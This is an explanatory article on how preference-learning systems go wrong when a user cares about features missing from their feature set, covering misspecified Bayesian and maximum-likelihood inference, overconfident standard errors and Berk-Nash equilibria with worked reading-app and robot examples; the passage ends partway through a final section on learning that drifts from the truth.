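# Hidden user preferences outside a learning system's feature set

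## What it means for a preference to lie outside the feature set

In preference learning, a branch of machine learning, a system infers a person's preferences from their behavior, such as which of two options they pick, how they demonstrate a task, or how they push a robot's arm when it goes wrong. Every such system describes the world through a limited list of properties, and people can care about properties that are not on the list. When they do, the system keeps fitting the properties it has, often with growing confidence, and its data may not reveal the error.

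Suppose a reading app records how well each article matches the topics a user follows, but not how calm its tone is, and the user cares about both. If she picks a measured article on interest rates over a furious one on the same subject, the app's data cannot account for her choice, because both articles have the same topic score. If she then passes over a shrill article on her favourite topic for a calm one on a topic she hardly follows, the app will treat that choice as evidence that she cares less about topics than she does.

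A learner's *feature set* is the set of properties it can use to predict or represent what a person values. Calmness is an *omitted feature* because the user values it and the feature set neither contains it nor can reproduce it. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, count an aspect of a task as captured if some mapping recovers it from the robot's features in every situation. By that standard, calmness would not be missing if the app stored punctuation and word choice, and these together determined how calm an article was. Bobu, Peng and colleagues also think it unrealistic to expect designers to list in advance everything that may matter to a person.

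The *hypothesis space* is the set of all accounts of the person's preferences that the learner can consider. The commonest one is linear:

value = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + wₖ × featureₖ

Each setting of the weights is one hypothesis. The weighted sum is an old form but still in use. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses it for a robot arm that carries coffee past people and laptops. A *reward model* is a learned function that scores options this way, or with a neural network instead of the weighted sum.

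The app's reward model has one weight, on topic match, but the user's real values need two. No setting of the single weight equals the true account. This is *misspecification*, which means that the truth is not in the hypothesis space. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* uses a slightly different definition, under which a model is mis-specified if no setting of its parameters matches the true distribution of the data. The two definitions usually agree, except when a wrong account predicts the data perfectly.

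### From choices to weights

People do not always pick the option they value more, so the learner needs an assumption about error. The usual one is the *noisy-choice model*, on which people pick better options more often, with random mistakes:

P(A over B) = exp(β·v(A)) / [exp(β·v(A)) + exp(β·v(B))]

Here v is the value of an option and β, which is zero or more, sets the noise. At β = 0 the choice is a coin flip, and when β is large the better option wins almost every time. If A is worth one unit more than B, A wins about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% at β = 3. For pairs of options this is the Bradley-Terry model. The version for many options, or for whole courses of action, is called Boltzmann rationality, which *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) describes as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. The probit model also describes noisy choices,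 but with a bell-curve error. In each case the learner looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

Only the product of β and value enters the formula, so doubling every weight and halving β does not change any prediction. Erratic choices can therefore be explained by either a low β or small weights.

In *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, the economist Train explains the randomness by splitting the benefit a person gets from an action into a part the researcher observes and a part she does not. Together the two parts fully determine the choice, which looks random only because the researcher sees just one of them. If the unseen part follows a logistic distribution, the probability of acting is exp(V)/(1 + exp(V)), where V is the observed part. This is the formula above with V as the (scaled) difference in value between two options.

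On this reading, calmness was in the app's model all along, as part of the noise. This is fairly harmless if calmness is unrelated to topic match, since the user's choices then merely look noisier. But if the outlets that cover her favourite topics also happen to write calmly, the weight on topic match will include some of the effect of tone. Train covers correlation between seen and unseen factors in a separate chapter. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) raises the same worry about language-model data, where a user's expertise can affect both the texts that enter the data and the answers the user prefers.

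### Three ways to leave a feature out

The simplest case is a feature that is absent from the inputs, as calmness is for the app. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, simulated this with a robot arm that feeds a patient from a spoon. They trained a reward model on pairwise preferences and then trained the robot to maximise it. When the reward model's inputs covered everything the preferences depended on, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time. When the inputs left out the food particles, it succeeded 4.0% of the time. The spoon reached the mouth, but the food fell off on the way. A robot that also lacked information about the food particles, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded 99.0% of the time. So the robot could feed the patient without this information, but the reward model needed it to learn what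 the preferences depended on.

A model can also receive a feature as input but be unable to represent how it affects the user's preferences. Suppose the app does store tone, and the user wants calm political news but lively sports reports. A weighted sum gives tone a single weight, so it cannot favor calm in one topic and liveliness in the other. Steinhardt illustrates the general problem with a straight line fitted to a curve. The best line depends on which stretch of the curve the data came from, and more data from the same stretch does not help.

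Neural networks loosen this limit, but the practical problem remains. In another task that Tien and colleagues simulated, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch by touching the right spot, moving the point of contact at least a minimum distance and keeping the force below a maximum. The reward model received all of these quantities as inputs, along with 52,326 comparisons to learn from. A robot trained on the learned reward succeeded 1.3% of the time, against 97.0% for one trained on the true reward. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a ready-made "scratched" indicator to the inputs. A large enough network could probably represent this feature, so the model failed to learn it rather than being unable to express it. The distinction makes no difference to the patient, but it matters to the engineer because the remedies differ. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations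 in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore separates badly learned features, which call for data augmentation, from missing ones, which call for new human input about the feature.

Finally, the model may be able to express a feature that never varies independently in the data. If the app has a weight for tone, but the articles on the user's topics are always the calm ones in its catalogue, no comparison can separate the weight on tone from the weight on topic. The feeding robot had this problem even with full information. In the training data the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth (which turns negative behind the head) tracked the absolute distance. The reward model came to rely on the signed distance. It predicted held-out preferences with 97.6% accuracy, but it rewarded moving the spoon towards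 and even behind the patient's head.

In this last case the hypothesis space contains the truth but the data are insufficient to identify it, so "misspecification" is not quite the right word. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the general rule that Bradley-Terry models identify differences in reward only over the comparisons that the data cover. Asking better questions can therefore fix the problem. Merker and colleagues study a similar case, in which a person demonstrates a task while paying little attention to one feature, such as how close the coffee passes to people. Their robot identifies the neglected feature from the demonstrations and then shows the person pairs of movements that differ in that feature. In simulation this beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when questions were few. But the method starts from a list of candidate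 features, so an app with no column for tone cannot deliberately pick out two articles that differ only in tone.

Two other errors can spoil the inference even when the feature set is complete. First, the learner may have the wrong model of how preferences turn into behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023) analyse this error in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that even a slightly wrong model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Second, the learner may have the wrong list of the options the person had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper buys the expensive peanuts because he never noticed the cheap ones, and a robot infers that he likes flashy packaging.

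### Three senses of "undetectable"

An error is undetectable in the strictest sense when no test on the available kind of data could reveal it. Two accounts of a person's preferences are *observationally equivalent* if they agree on the probability of every possible observation of that kind. Skalse and Abate use "ambiguity" for the way a behavioural model sorts reward functions into groups that produce identical behaviour. Their set-up also shows that a wrong model can fit the data perfectly. Let g be the real process that turns the true reward R* into behaviour, and let f be the different process that the learner assumes. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*), so its predictions are exact.

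The reading app can have the same problem. If calmness rises in exact proportion to topic match across the catalogue, a user who values both makes the same choices as a user who values only topic match, but somewhat more. Another million choices from that catalogue would not distinguish the two. Articles that break the pattern would, and other kinds of evidence, such as asking the user, might too.

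A weaker sense covers errors that a learner could discover by examining the data available to it. Suppose the app has the full text of every article the user chose or skipped, but keeps only a monthly count of articles read per topic, because under its model nothing else bears on what she wants. The texts would show that she repeatedly chooses the calmer article within a topic, but the counts leave this out. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) summarises an explanation of this kind from the economists Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein. A mistaken theory can survive even when the full data would make it look infinitely less likely than a rival, because its holder attends only to a coarse summary, which is all that matters if the theory is true. Such an error is *attentionally stable*. More data of the same sort will not correct it, because the holder will summarise the new data in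 the same way.

In the third and most ordinary sense, the misfit appears in the data, but the learner treats it as noise. The noisy-choice model makes this easy because, for any finite β, it gives every available choice a positive probability, so no single choice can contradict the model outright. By contrast, when the assumed list of options is wrong, a choice from outside the list has probability zero and exposes the mistake at once, as Freedman and colleagues point out.

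Steinhardt gives the example of a record of drink purchases that leaves out the day's temperature. People want cold drinks in hot weather. A model fitted to the record may attribute this preference to another variable that correlates with heat, raise its estimate of how much tastes vary, or assign the drinks more similar values so that chance explains more of the purchases. It will probably do some of each.

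Steinhardt and Evans ran a small simulation of this. A person called Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last. The model assumes that she is rational apart from random error, so it doesn't account for procrastination. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she does the task on day nine, the estimate of how much she cares jumps back to roughly where it began, because a high level of noise now accounts for the whole sequence. The model is wrong about how Alice chooses rather than which features she values, but the effects of an omitted feature can be attributed to noise in the same way.

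A richer model may be more prone to this problem than a simpler one. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, concede that a person can want something outside the robot's hypothesis space while the robot still explains the input fairly well and attributes the rest to slight noise. The more expressive the space, the more often some hypothesis will fit any given input. Only a lot more input can expose the problem, once no single hypothesis fits all of it.

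### Why uncertainty over hypotheses does not help by itself

An obvious precaution is to have the learner keep a probability for every hypothesis instead of one best guess, so that it can act carefully while it is unsure. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, explain why this falls short: such methods work out which hypothesis might be correct, and never consider whether any of them is. The reason is visible in Bayes' rule, where θ stands for a hypothesis:

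P(θ | data) = P(data | θ)·P(θ) / Σ P(data | θ′)·P(θ′)

The denominator in Bayes' rule sums only over the hypothesis space, so the resulting probabilities add up to one however badly every hypothesis fits. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely at the start, and the first gives the user's choices a probability of one in a billion while the second gives them one in a trillion. The learner ends up 99.9% sure of the first. Any explanation outside the space has probability zero both before and after the data arrive.

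The 2018 paper has a physical example. A person pushes a robot's arm to keep it away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance to people, but it does have one for distance to the table, and her push happens to change that as well. The standard update concludes that she wants the arm closer to the table. When Bobu and colleagues recorded such pushes from 12 people, they found that corrections aimed at a feature the robot lacked still shifted the features it had by a non-negligible amount. (Their proposed cure is a robot that estimates how well any of its hypotheses explains the push before learning from it.)

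A commenter under Steinhardt's post objects that a capable learner would not keep fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve, but would try other families of curves until one fitted. That seems right where the inputs hold the relevant information and the misfit is visible. Trying other curves helps much less with the reading app, whose inputs contain nothing about tone, and doesn't help at all where the wrong account already fits perfectly.

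Collecting more choices does not make up for a gap in the feature set either. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that sees a distorted version of the features people use to choose. The bound on the learner's error has three parts: a statistical part, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons; a part from the regularisation used in fitting; and a part from the distortion, which does not depend on the number of comparisons. With enough comparisons, the statistical part nearly vanishes, but the learner can still assign high confidence to the wrong weights.

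## Where learning ends when every available hypothesis is wrong

A learner whose feature set omits something the user cares about can become confident in the wrong weights. Statisticians have known since the 1960s that, under fairly mild conditions, such a learner settles on the available hypothesis whose predictions come closest to the truth. Its confidence in that hypothesis grows much as it would if the hypothesis were true. These results assume that the learner's actions don't affect the data it receives, as when a user rates articles that an editor picked. The analysis is more complicated when the learner's own recommendations determine what it sees.

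### Kullback-Leibler divergence

"Closest" has a precise meaning here. Let q be the true distribution of the observations and q_θ the distribution that hypothesis θ gives them. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the hypothesis from the truth is

KL(q‖q_θ) = E[log q(Y) − log q_θ(Y)]

where the average runs over observations Y drawn from the truth. It measures how much log-probability the hypothesis loses per observation, compared with someone who knows the true distribution. It is zero only if the two distributions match.

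For a coin that lands heads with probability p, and a hypothesis that puts this probability at θ, the formula becomes

KL = p·log(p/θ) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − θ))

With a fair coin and natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.020 for θ = 0.6, 0.087 for θ = 0.3, 0.144 for θ = 0.25 and 0.511 for θ = 0.9. Swapping the two distributions can change the divergence. If the coin really lands heads 90% of the time and the hypothesis is that it is fair, the divergence is 0.368 instead of 0.511.

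A learner cannot calculate these numbers because it does not know q, but it can still rank its hypotheses. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) points out that the difference in divergence between two hypotheses equals the difference in their average log-loss. Log-loss is minus the log of the probability that a hypothesis gave to what happened. The learner can estimate it from its data, so it can find out which hypothesis has the lowest divergence without finding out how low that divergence is.

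### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to Bayesian beliefs when the truth lies outside the hypothesis space. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, prove a version that also gives the speed. It has four conditions:

- The observations are independent draws from one true distribution.
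- The parameters form a closed and bounded set, and the probability of each observation varies continuously with them.
- The ratio between the true probability of an observation and the probability under any hypothesis stays within limits that may depend on the observation but have a finite average.
- The prior density stays above some positive number everywhere in the set.

The *best-fit parameters* are those with the smallest divergence from the truth. Take any closed set C of hypotheses that contains none of them, and let ρ be the gap between the smallest divergence in C and the smallest divergence overall. After t observations,

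posterior probability of C ≤ L·exp(−t·(ρ − a term that shrinks to zero))

for some constant L. The probability of everything except the best fit, or its close neighbours, therefore falls exponentially. None of the four conditions requires the truth to be in the hypothesis space. If it is there, the smallest divergence is zero and the learner finds the truth. If not, the learner's beliefs close in on the best-fit parameter instead.

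The proof rests on the law of large numbers. Dividing the probability that each hypothesis gave the data by the true probability of the data leaves the posterior unchanged. The log of this ratio is a sum with one term per observation, and its average tends to −KL(q‖q_θ). After t observations, each hypothesis therefore has a weight of roughly

prior weight × exp(−t·KL(q‖q_θ))

Continuity and the limits on the ratio make this approximation hold across the whole space at once. Let m be the smallest divergence. The hypotheses in C have a total weight of at most about exp(−t(m + ρ)). Those within a small distance δ of the minimum have a total weight of at least about exp(−t(m + δ)) times their prior probability, which is positive by the last condition. Dividing the first bound by the second gives a constant times exp(−t(ρ − δ)). Esponda and Pouzo set δ to half the gap, but a smaller δ can bring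 the rate arbitrarily close to ρ.

The paper illustrates the result with a fair coin and a learner that considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as the probability of heads. The learner's belief settles on 0.6, whose average log-likelihood is 0.067 nats per flip higher than that of the runner-up, 0.3. If the learner starts with even odds and sees 50 heads in 100 flips, it favors 0.6 over 0.3 by about 790 to 1. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the odds are about 10²⁹ to 1.

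Anyone who checked 0.6 against the data would reject it. A coin with that bias should give about 600 heads in 1,000 flips, with a standard deviation of about 15, so 500 is far below the expected range. But Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, so it still favors 0.6 because the other three fit even worse.

### Beliefs that never settle

If several hypotheses tie for best fit, the theorem says only that the learner's belief ends up somewhere among them. Berk showed that it need not converge any further. Suppose the coin is fair and the only candidates are 0.25 and 0.75, which both have a divergence of 0.144. Each tail triples the odds of 0.25 against 0.75, and each head divides them by three, so

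log odds = starting log odds + log 3 × (tails − heads)

This is a random walk without drift, so it eventually passes every positive and negative value and returns to zero infinitely often. The learner becomes nearly certain of 0.25, then nearly certain of 0.75, and keeps switching forever, whatever its prior, as long as the prior did not rule out either value.

The learner also spends very little of this time in doubt. After 10,000 flips, the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails has a standard deviation of 100. If the learner started at even odds, a difference of 100 leads it to favor one candidate by 3¹⁰⁰ to one, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to one. It has a 96% chance of being more than 99% sure of one candidate, although both are equally wrong.

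The learner would have assigned this outcome zero probability, because a theorem by the mathematician Doob implies that a Bayesian's beliefs converge with probability one under its own prior. A learner that is sure the coin has a bias of either 0.25 or 0.75 is also sure that enough flips will reveal which. Esponda and Pouzo note that this argument does not apply to data from a source outside the model.

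Exact ties are rare, but a near tie can look like one for a long time. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the learner eventually settles on 0.75, the better of the two candidates. But after 2,500 flips it still has about a one-in-six chance of favoring 0.25.

### An omitted feature, worked through

The same reasoning shows what the reading app will conclude about its user. Suppose she now rates articles on a numerical scale. Let x₁ be an article's topic match and x₂ its calmness, both with mean zero and variance 1, jointly normal, and with a correlation of 0.5 across the catalogue. Her ratings are

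rating = x₁ + 2·x₂ + noise

and the noise is normal, has variance 1 and is independent of both features. The app records only x₁. It fits the model rating = w·x₁ + noise, and assumes that the noise has variance 1.

With normal noise of fixed variance, the weight with the smallest divergence is also the one with the smallest average squared error. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, give the general formula for it. (This is Richard Berk, not the Robert Berk of the theorem.) For a single feature with mean zero it reduces to

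w* = E[x₁·rating] / E[x₁²] = (E[x₁²] + 2·E[x₁·x₂]) / E[x₁²] = 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2

If tone stays the same, one more unit of topic match raises the user's rating by 1. The app's estimate converges to 2 because articles that match her topics also tend to be calm, and the app attributes the effect of calm tone to topic match. Econometricians call this *omitted-variable bias*. In general, the learned weight equals the true weight plus the omitted feature's weight times the slope from regressing the omitted feature on the recorded one.

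More ratings make the app more certain that the weight is not 1. The average squared error at weight w is 4 + (w − 2)², so under the app's model, each rating lowers the log-probability of weight 1 by an average of half a unit relative to weight 2. After 100 ratings, the log odds against weight 1 average 50, which corresponds to about 5 × 10²¹ to 1.

If calmness were unrelated to topic match, the formula would give the correct weight of 1. With pairwise choices instead of ratings, even an unrelated omitted feature changes the estimate. Suppose the user picks article A over article B whenever the same sum, applied to the differences between the articles, is positive, and those differences are also normal with variance 1. A probit model with unit noise would then learn a weight of 1/√5, or about 0.45, because her concern for tone acts as additional noise. If tone is unrelated to each recorded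 feature, all their weights shrink by the same factor, so their relative sizes don't change.

### Standard errors that are too small

To see how certain the app should be, split calmness into the part that topic match predicts and the rest: x₂ = 0.5·x₁ + u. The remainder u has variance 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and is independent of x₁. Substituting this into the formula for the ratings gives

rating = 2·x₁ + (2u + noise)

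The app treats the whole bracket as noise with variance 1, but the bracket's variance is 4 × 0.75 + 1 = 4. Since x₁ has variance 1, the standard error of the weight after n ratings is √(noise variance / n). After 10,000 ratings, the app therefore reports a standard error of √(1/10,000) = 0.01, but the true standard error is √(4/10,000) = 0.02.

The app's 95% interval extends about 0.02 on either side of its estimate. Over many repetitions, the interval would contain the best-fit weight of 2 only about 67% of the time. The weight with tone held fixed lies about a hundred reported standard errors from the estimate.

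Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that with a smooth model and enough data, a Bayesian's posterior approaches a bell curve around the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable. This holds even if the model is wrong, but the curve can then have the wrong width. In their example, the learner estimates an average and assumes a variance of 1. It reports an interval of z/√n on either side of its estimate, when the correct distance is zσ/√n, where σ² is the real variance and z depends on the chosen confidence level. A nominal 95% interval can therefore contain the best-fit value almost never or almost always.

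*5601 Notes* (Geyer, 2003), a set of lecture notes, derives the two widths. Let J be the curvature of the average log-likelihood at its peak, and let V be the variance across observations of the slope of each one's log-likelihood at that point. With n observations, the posterior has variance 1/(nJ), while the estimate has variance V/(nJ²). If the model is correct, J and V are equal and the two formulas agree. In the ratings example, the slope for one article is x₁ times the leftover, so V is 4, while J is 1. Statisticians call V/J² the sandwich formula because, with several parameters, V sits between two copies of the inverse of J.

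Learners that do not use Bayes' rule have the same problem. The econometrician Halbert White showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) that maximum likelihood under a wrong model also converges to the best-fit parameter, which may not equal the quantity the researcher wanted. He also showed that the standard significance tests are invalid in this situation, and offered replacements.

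Buja and colleagues found large differences between the usual and sandwich standard errors in real data. They regressed homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on income, vacancy, land use and the share of minority residents. For the share of industrial land, the usual standard error was 0.32 and the sandwich standard error was 0.59, enough to make an apparently clear effect doubtful. For median income, the usual standard error was too large, at 0.19 against 0.11.

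Correcting the standard error does not correct the weight. White also derived tests for misspecification from the relation between J and V, and such a test would notice that the app's ratings are noisier than it assumes. The obvious repair is to let the app estimate the noise variance as well. It would then find a variance of 4 and report a standard error of 0.02, both of which are right, and it would still put the weight at 2. Its model would now give the exact distribution of ratings at every level of topic match, so the test would have nothing left to find. (A user who cared only about topics, with a weight of 2 and noisier ratings, would produce the same data.)

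The statistician David Freedman, who was sceptical of such corrections in general, argues in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2006) that if a model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are too, and the sandwich is unlikely to help much. The app's model of its user is not close to correct, so the sandwich gives an accurate margin of error for the wrong quantity. Researchers are still working on the width problem. *Variational bagging* (2025), for example, proposes a remedy based on bagging, which combines results from resampled versions of the data.

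### When Bayesian learning misses the best fit

The app at least reaches the best hypothesis it has. In richer models, a Bayesian learner may take extremely long to do so, or perhaps never will. Kleijn and van der Vaart extended Berk's result to infinite-dimensional models in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), but Grünwald and van Ommen stress that the strongest theorems of this kind need much stricter conditions than the equivalent theorems for correct models.

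Grünwald and van Ommen simulated a learner that used ordinary linear regression and could choose how many features to include, up to 50 or 100. Only the first four mattered. A coin toss decided whether each data point was noisy or "easy", with all the features and the outcome exactly zero, but the learner assumed that noise was equally strong everywhere. The best available hypothesis used just the four relevant features and gave the correct average outcome for every input.

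The learner still moved its belief to models with more and more irrelevant features. Its predictions were poor, and it overestimated their accuracy. When the researchers made the noise uniform, the same learner did very well, and raising the maximum number of features from 50 to 100 made no difference. With uneven noise it recovered eventually, but it needed far more data when the maximum was 100. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as a strong sign, though not a proof, that a learner with an unlimited supply of features would never recover. Grünwald and Langford had already proved that a learner can fail to recover in a more artificial classification problem.

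This happens because a Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted average of its hypotheses. An average of several bad hypotheses can have a lower log-loss than the best single one, so the data can keep supporting the mixture. Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, raises the probability of the data to a power below one, so the learner updates more slowly. It chooses the power by testing how well individual hypotheses drawn from the posterior predict the next observation, rather than how well their average does. In the simulations, SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right.

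They describe their set-up as "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to determine whether real data behave like this. Omitted features are some reason for concern because they can easily produce uneven noise. If political articles vary widely in tone and recipes hardly at all, the user's ratings of political articles will look much noisier to an app that does not record tone. A long list of additional features would not necessarily help if tone were still missing, and in these simulations a longer list delayed the recovery.

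### What the best fit is good for

If the learner reaches the best-fit parameter, no other single hypothesis in its space has a lower average log-loss on new data from the same source. Grünwald and van Ommen show that for linear models this parameter also has the lowest average squared error and, if the learner estimates the noise variance too, "correctly predicts how well it predicts". They add that these further benefits hold for only some models.

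The biased weight gives the app more accurate rating predictions. Across the catalogue, a weight of 2 has an average squared error of 4, compared with 5 for a weight of 1. The app cannot observe tone, so using topic match as a clue to it improves the predictions.

The limit theorems do not guarantee that the weights describe what the user values, and for individual articles the predicted rating can be far from the user's own. For an article one standard deviation above average in topic match and one below in calmness, the app predicts a rating of 2, but the user would give it −1 on average. Such articles are fairly uncommon in the catalogue, so they have little effect on the average error, but an app that chooses articles by topic match alone cannot avoid them.

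The guarantee also stops holding when the source of the data changes. Buja and colleagues emphasise that once a linear model is wrong, its best-fit slopes depend on how the features are distributed, so the app's weight depends on both the catalogue and the user. Suppose the outlets that cover her topics turn shrill, and the correlation between topic match and calmness goes from 0.5 to −0.5. Her tastes haven't changed, but the best-fit weight is now 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0. The old weight of 2 has an average squared error of 8 on the new articles, twice the error of ignoring topics.

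New ratings will gradually pull the estimate down. If the app had 10,000 ratings from the old catalogue, its estimate will be close to 1 after 10,000 ratings from the new one. That happens to be the correct weight with tone held fixed, but the estimate will keep falling towards 0 as more ratings come in.

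## When the learner's own choices produce its data

In the example so far, an editor picked the articles and the app only recorded ratings. When the app picks the articles itself, it gets ratings only for what it shows, and what it shows depends on what it has already learned. Different ways of choosing articles lead to different best-fit weights, so we have to solve for the app's final weight and its final choices together.

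### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Let Q(·|a) be the true distribution of what the learner observes after action a, and Q_θ(·|a) the distribution that hypothesis θ gives. Let σ(a) be the share of the time that the learner spends on action a. The best-fit parameters for σ are those that minimise

Σ σ(a)·KL(Q(·|a)‖Q_θ(·|a))

where the sum runs over actions. An action that the learner never takes has weight zero, so a hypothesis can be badly wrong about it at no cost.

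In 2016 the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined a resting point for this process. A distribution σ over actions is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if some belief about θ meets two conditions:

- **Optimality.** Every action that σ uses has the highest expected payoff under the belief.
- **Belief restriction.** The belief gives positive probability only to best-fit parameters for σ.

A wrong belief can meet both. Suppose that each day the app shows the user either a feed on her topics or a general news feed, and she rates the whole feed. Her rating is still topic match + 2 × calmness + noise with variance 1. The app still records only topic match and fits rating = w × topic match + noise.

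| | Topic match | Calmness | Her average rating | App's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic feed | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | w |
| General feed | −1 | 2 | 3 | −w |

The app is designed to get high ratings, so it shows the topic feed when w is positive and the general feed when w is negative. The general feed is actually better by one point.

If the app always shows the topic feed, the divergence at weight w is (2 − w)²/2. This is smallest at w = 2, so the belief restriction requires the app to assign probability 1 to that weight. At w = 2 the app predicts a rating of 2 for the topic feed and −2 for the general feed, so showing the topic feed is optimal. Both conditions hold, and the app can show the worse feed forever. Its prediction for the general feed is five points too low, but it never shows that feed and so never collects a rating that would reveal the error.

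Always showing the general feed is also an equilibrium. The best-fit weight is then −3, so the app predicts 3 for the general feed and −3 for the topic feed. This leads it to show the right feed, although the weight wrongly implies that she dislikes her topics.

There is also an equilibrium in which the app uses both feeds. If it shows the topic feed on a share s of days, the best-fit weight is 2s − 3(1 − s) = 5s − 3. At s = 0.6 this is zero, so the app predicts a rating of 0 for either feed and has no reason to prefer one, even though the true averages are 2 and 3.

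By the same formula, occasional experiments help little. If the app shows the general feed on a random 10% of days, the best-fit weight falls from 2 to 1.5, and the app still chooses the topic feed on the other 90%. It would have to show the general feed on more than 40% of days before that choice changed, and even then no single weight could represent a user who likes both feeds.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

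*Self-confirming equilibrium*, an older concept that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine developed for games in 1993, has a stricter condition on beliefs. The learner's predictions must be exactly right for every action it takes, but they can be wrong for actions it never takes. The app that always shows the topic feed satisfies this condition, since it correctly predicts an average rating of 2. The 60–40 mixture does not, because the app's predictions are wrong for both feeds.

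Esponda and Pouzo stress that a self-confirming equilibrium does not require a wrong model. Suppose the app does record tone, but estimates the weights as 2 on topic match and 0 on calmness. It again predicts 2 for the topic feed and −2 for the general feed, so it shows only the topic feed. The true weights, 1 and 2, are in its hypothesis space, but they also predict 2 for the topic feed, so the app's data cannot distinguish them from its estimate. Showing the general feed for a few days would let the app identify the true weights. With averages of 2 for the topic feed and 3 for the general feed, the weights must satisfy w₁ + 0.5·w₂ = 2 and −w₁ + 2·w₂ = 3, and the only solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2.

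Here the error comes purely from a lack of experimentation. Esponda and Pouzo (2021), in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, call this the hallmark of the literature on self-confirming equilibrium. If the app has no feature for tone, the same experiment produces ratings that no weight can fit.

### When behaviour settles and when it cycles

If a learner's actions settle down, they do so at a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Once the learner takes the same action nearly all the time, its beliefs concentrate on whatever best fits the data from that action, and it would switch if the action were not optimal under those beliefs. But an equilibrium need not attract a learner that starts nearby. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack showed in 2021 that, when there are finitely many possible outcomes (such as star ratings), an action reliably attracts nearby learners if and only if it is the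 single best choice under every belief that its own data can support. Always showing the topic feed and always showing the general feed both meet this condition.

Sometimes no single action is an equilibrium. Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can keep changing the price forever. In the version that Esponda and Pouzo work through, the monopolist charges 2 or 10 and sells on average 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The monopolist's model is

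sales = α − β × price + noise

with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The line through both true averages needs α = 42 and β = 4, which the model excludes.

After a long run at the low price, the best-fit line has α = 40 and β = 3. It predicts revenue of 100 at the high price and 68 at the low one, so the monopolist raises the price. After a long run at the high price, every best-fit line predicts revenue of 20 at the high price and more than 53 at the low one, so the monopolist cuts the price. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist mixes the two prices, charging the high one 1/36 of the time.

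Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, found a way to predict behaviour that never settles, by following the frequency of each action instead of the actions themselves. Let σₜ be the list of shares after t rounds, and let e be a list with a one for the next action and zeros elsewhere. Then

σₜ₊₁ = σₜ + (e − σₜ)/(t + 1)

The next action depends on beliefs. After many rounds, however, beliefs concentrate near the best fit for σₜ, so the next action depends roughly on σₜ alone. The steps also shrink, and random errors average out. The shares therefore come to follow a smooth path whose direction is

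dσ/dτ ∈ (optimal actions under the best fit for σ) − σ

where τ is a slowed-down version of time. This is a *differential inclusion* rather than a differential equation because the learner is sometimes indifferent between actions, and then the path can go in more than one direction.

For the monopolist, the share of high prices rises whenever it is below 1/36 and falls whenever it is above. It therefore converges to 1/36 with probability one, although the price never stops changing. The true revenues are 68 at the low price and 20 at the high price, so the cycling costs the monopolist about 1.3 per period, or 2%. For the reading app, the topic feed's share instead moves away from 0.6, growing towards 1 if it is above and shrinking towards 0 if it is below. The method alone cannot rule out that the share ends up at exactly 0.6.

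### Learning that moves away from the truth

A learner can even start with the right belief and lose it. Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack (2018) studied people who overrate their own ability and try to learn something else about their situation. In the version that Esponda and Pouzo present, an agent chooses an effort level a and produces

output = (ability + a) × θ + noise

where θ is the return to effort. Suppose that the agent's ability is really 1, but she is certain that it is 2. Let the true θ be 2 and let effort cost a²/2, so that the best effort equals θ.

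If she starts by believing that θ is 2, she chooses an effort of 2 and expects an output of 8. The actual average is (1 + 2) × 2 = 6. She will not question her ability, so she concludes that θ is 6/4 = 1.5 and cuts her effort to 1.5. Average output is then 5, below the 5.25 she expected, so she lowers her estimate again, to 1.43. If she collects plenty of data at each step, her estimate and her effort both approach √2, or about 1.41. Each cut in effort makes her overestimated ability a larger part of the output she expects, so she has to lower her estimate of θ further to match the actual output.

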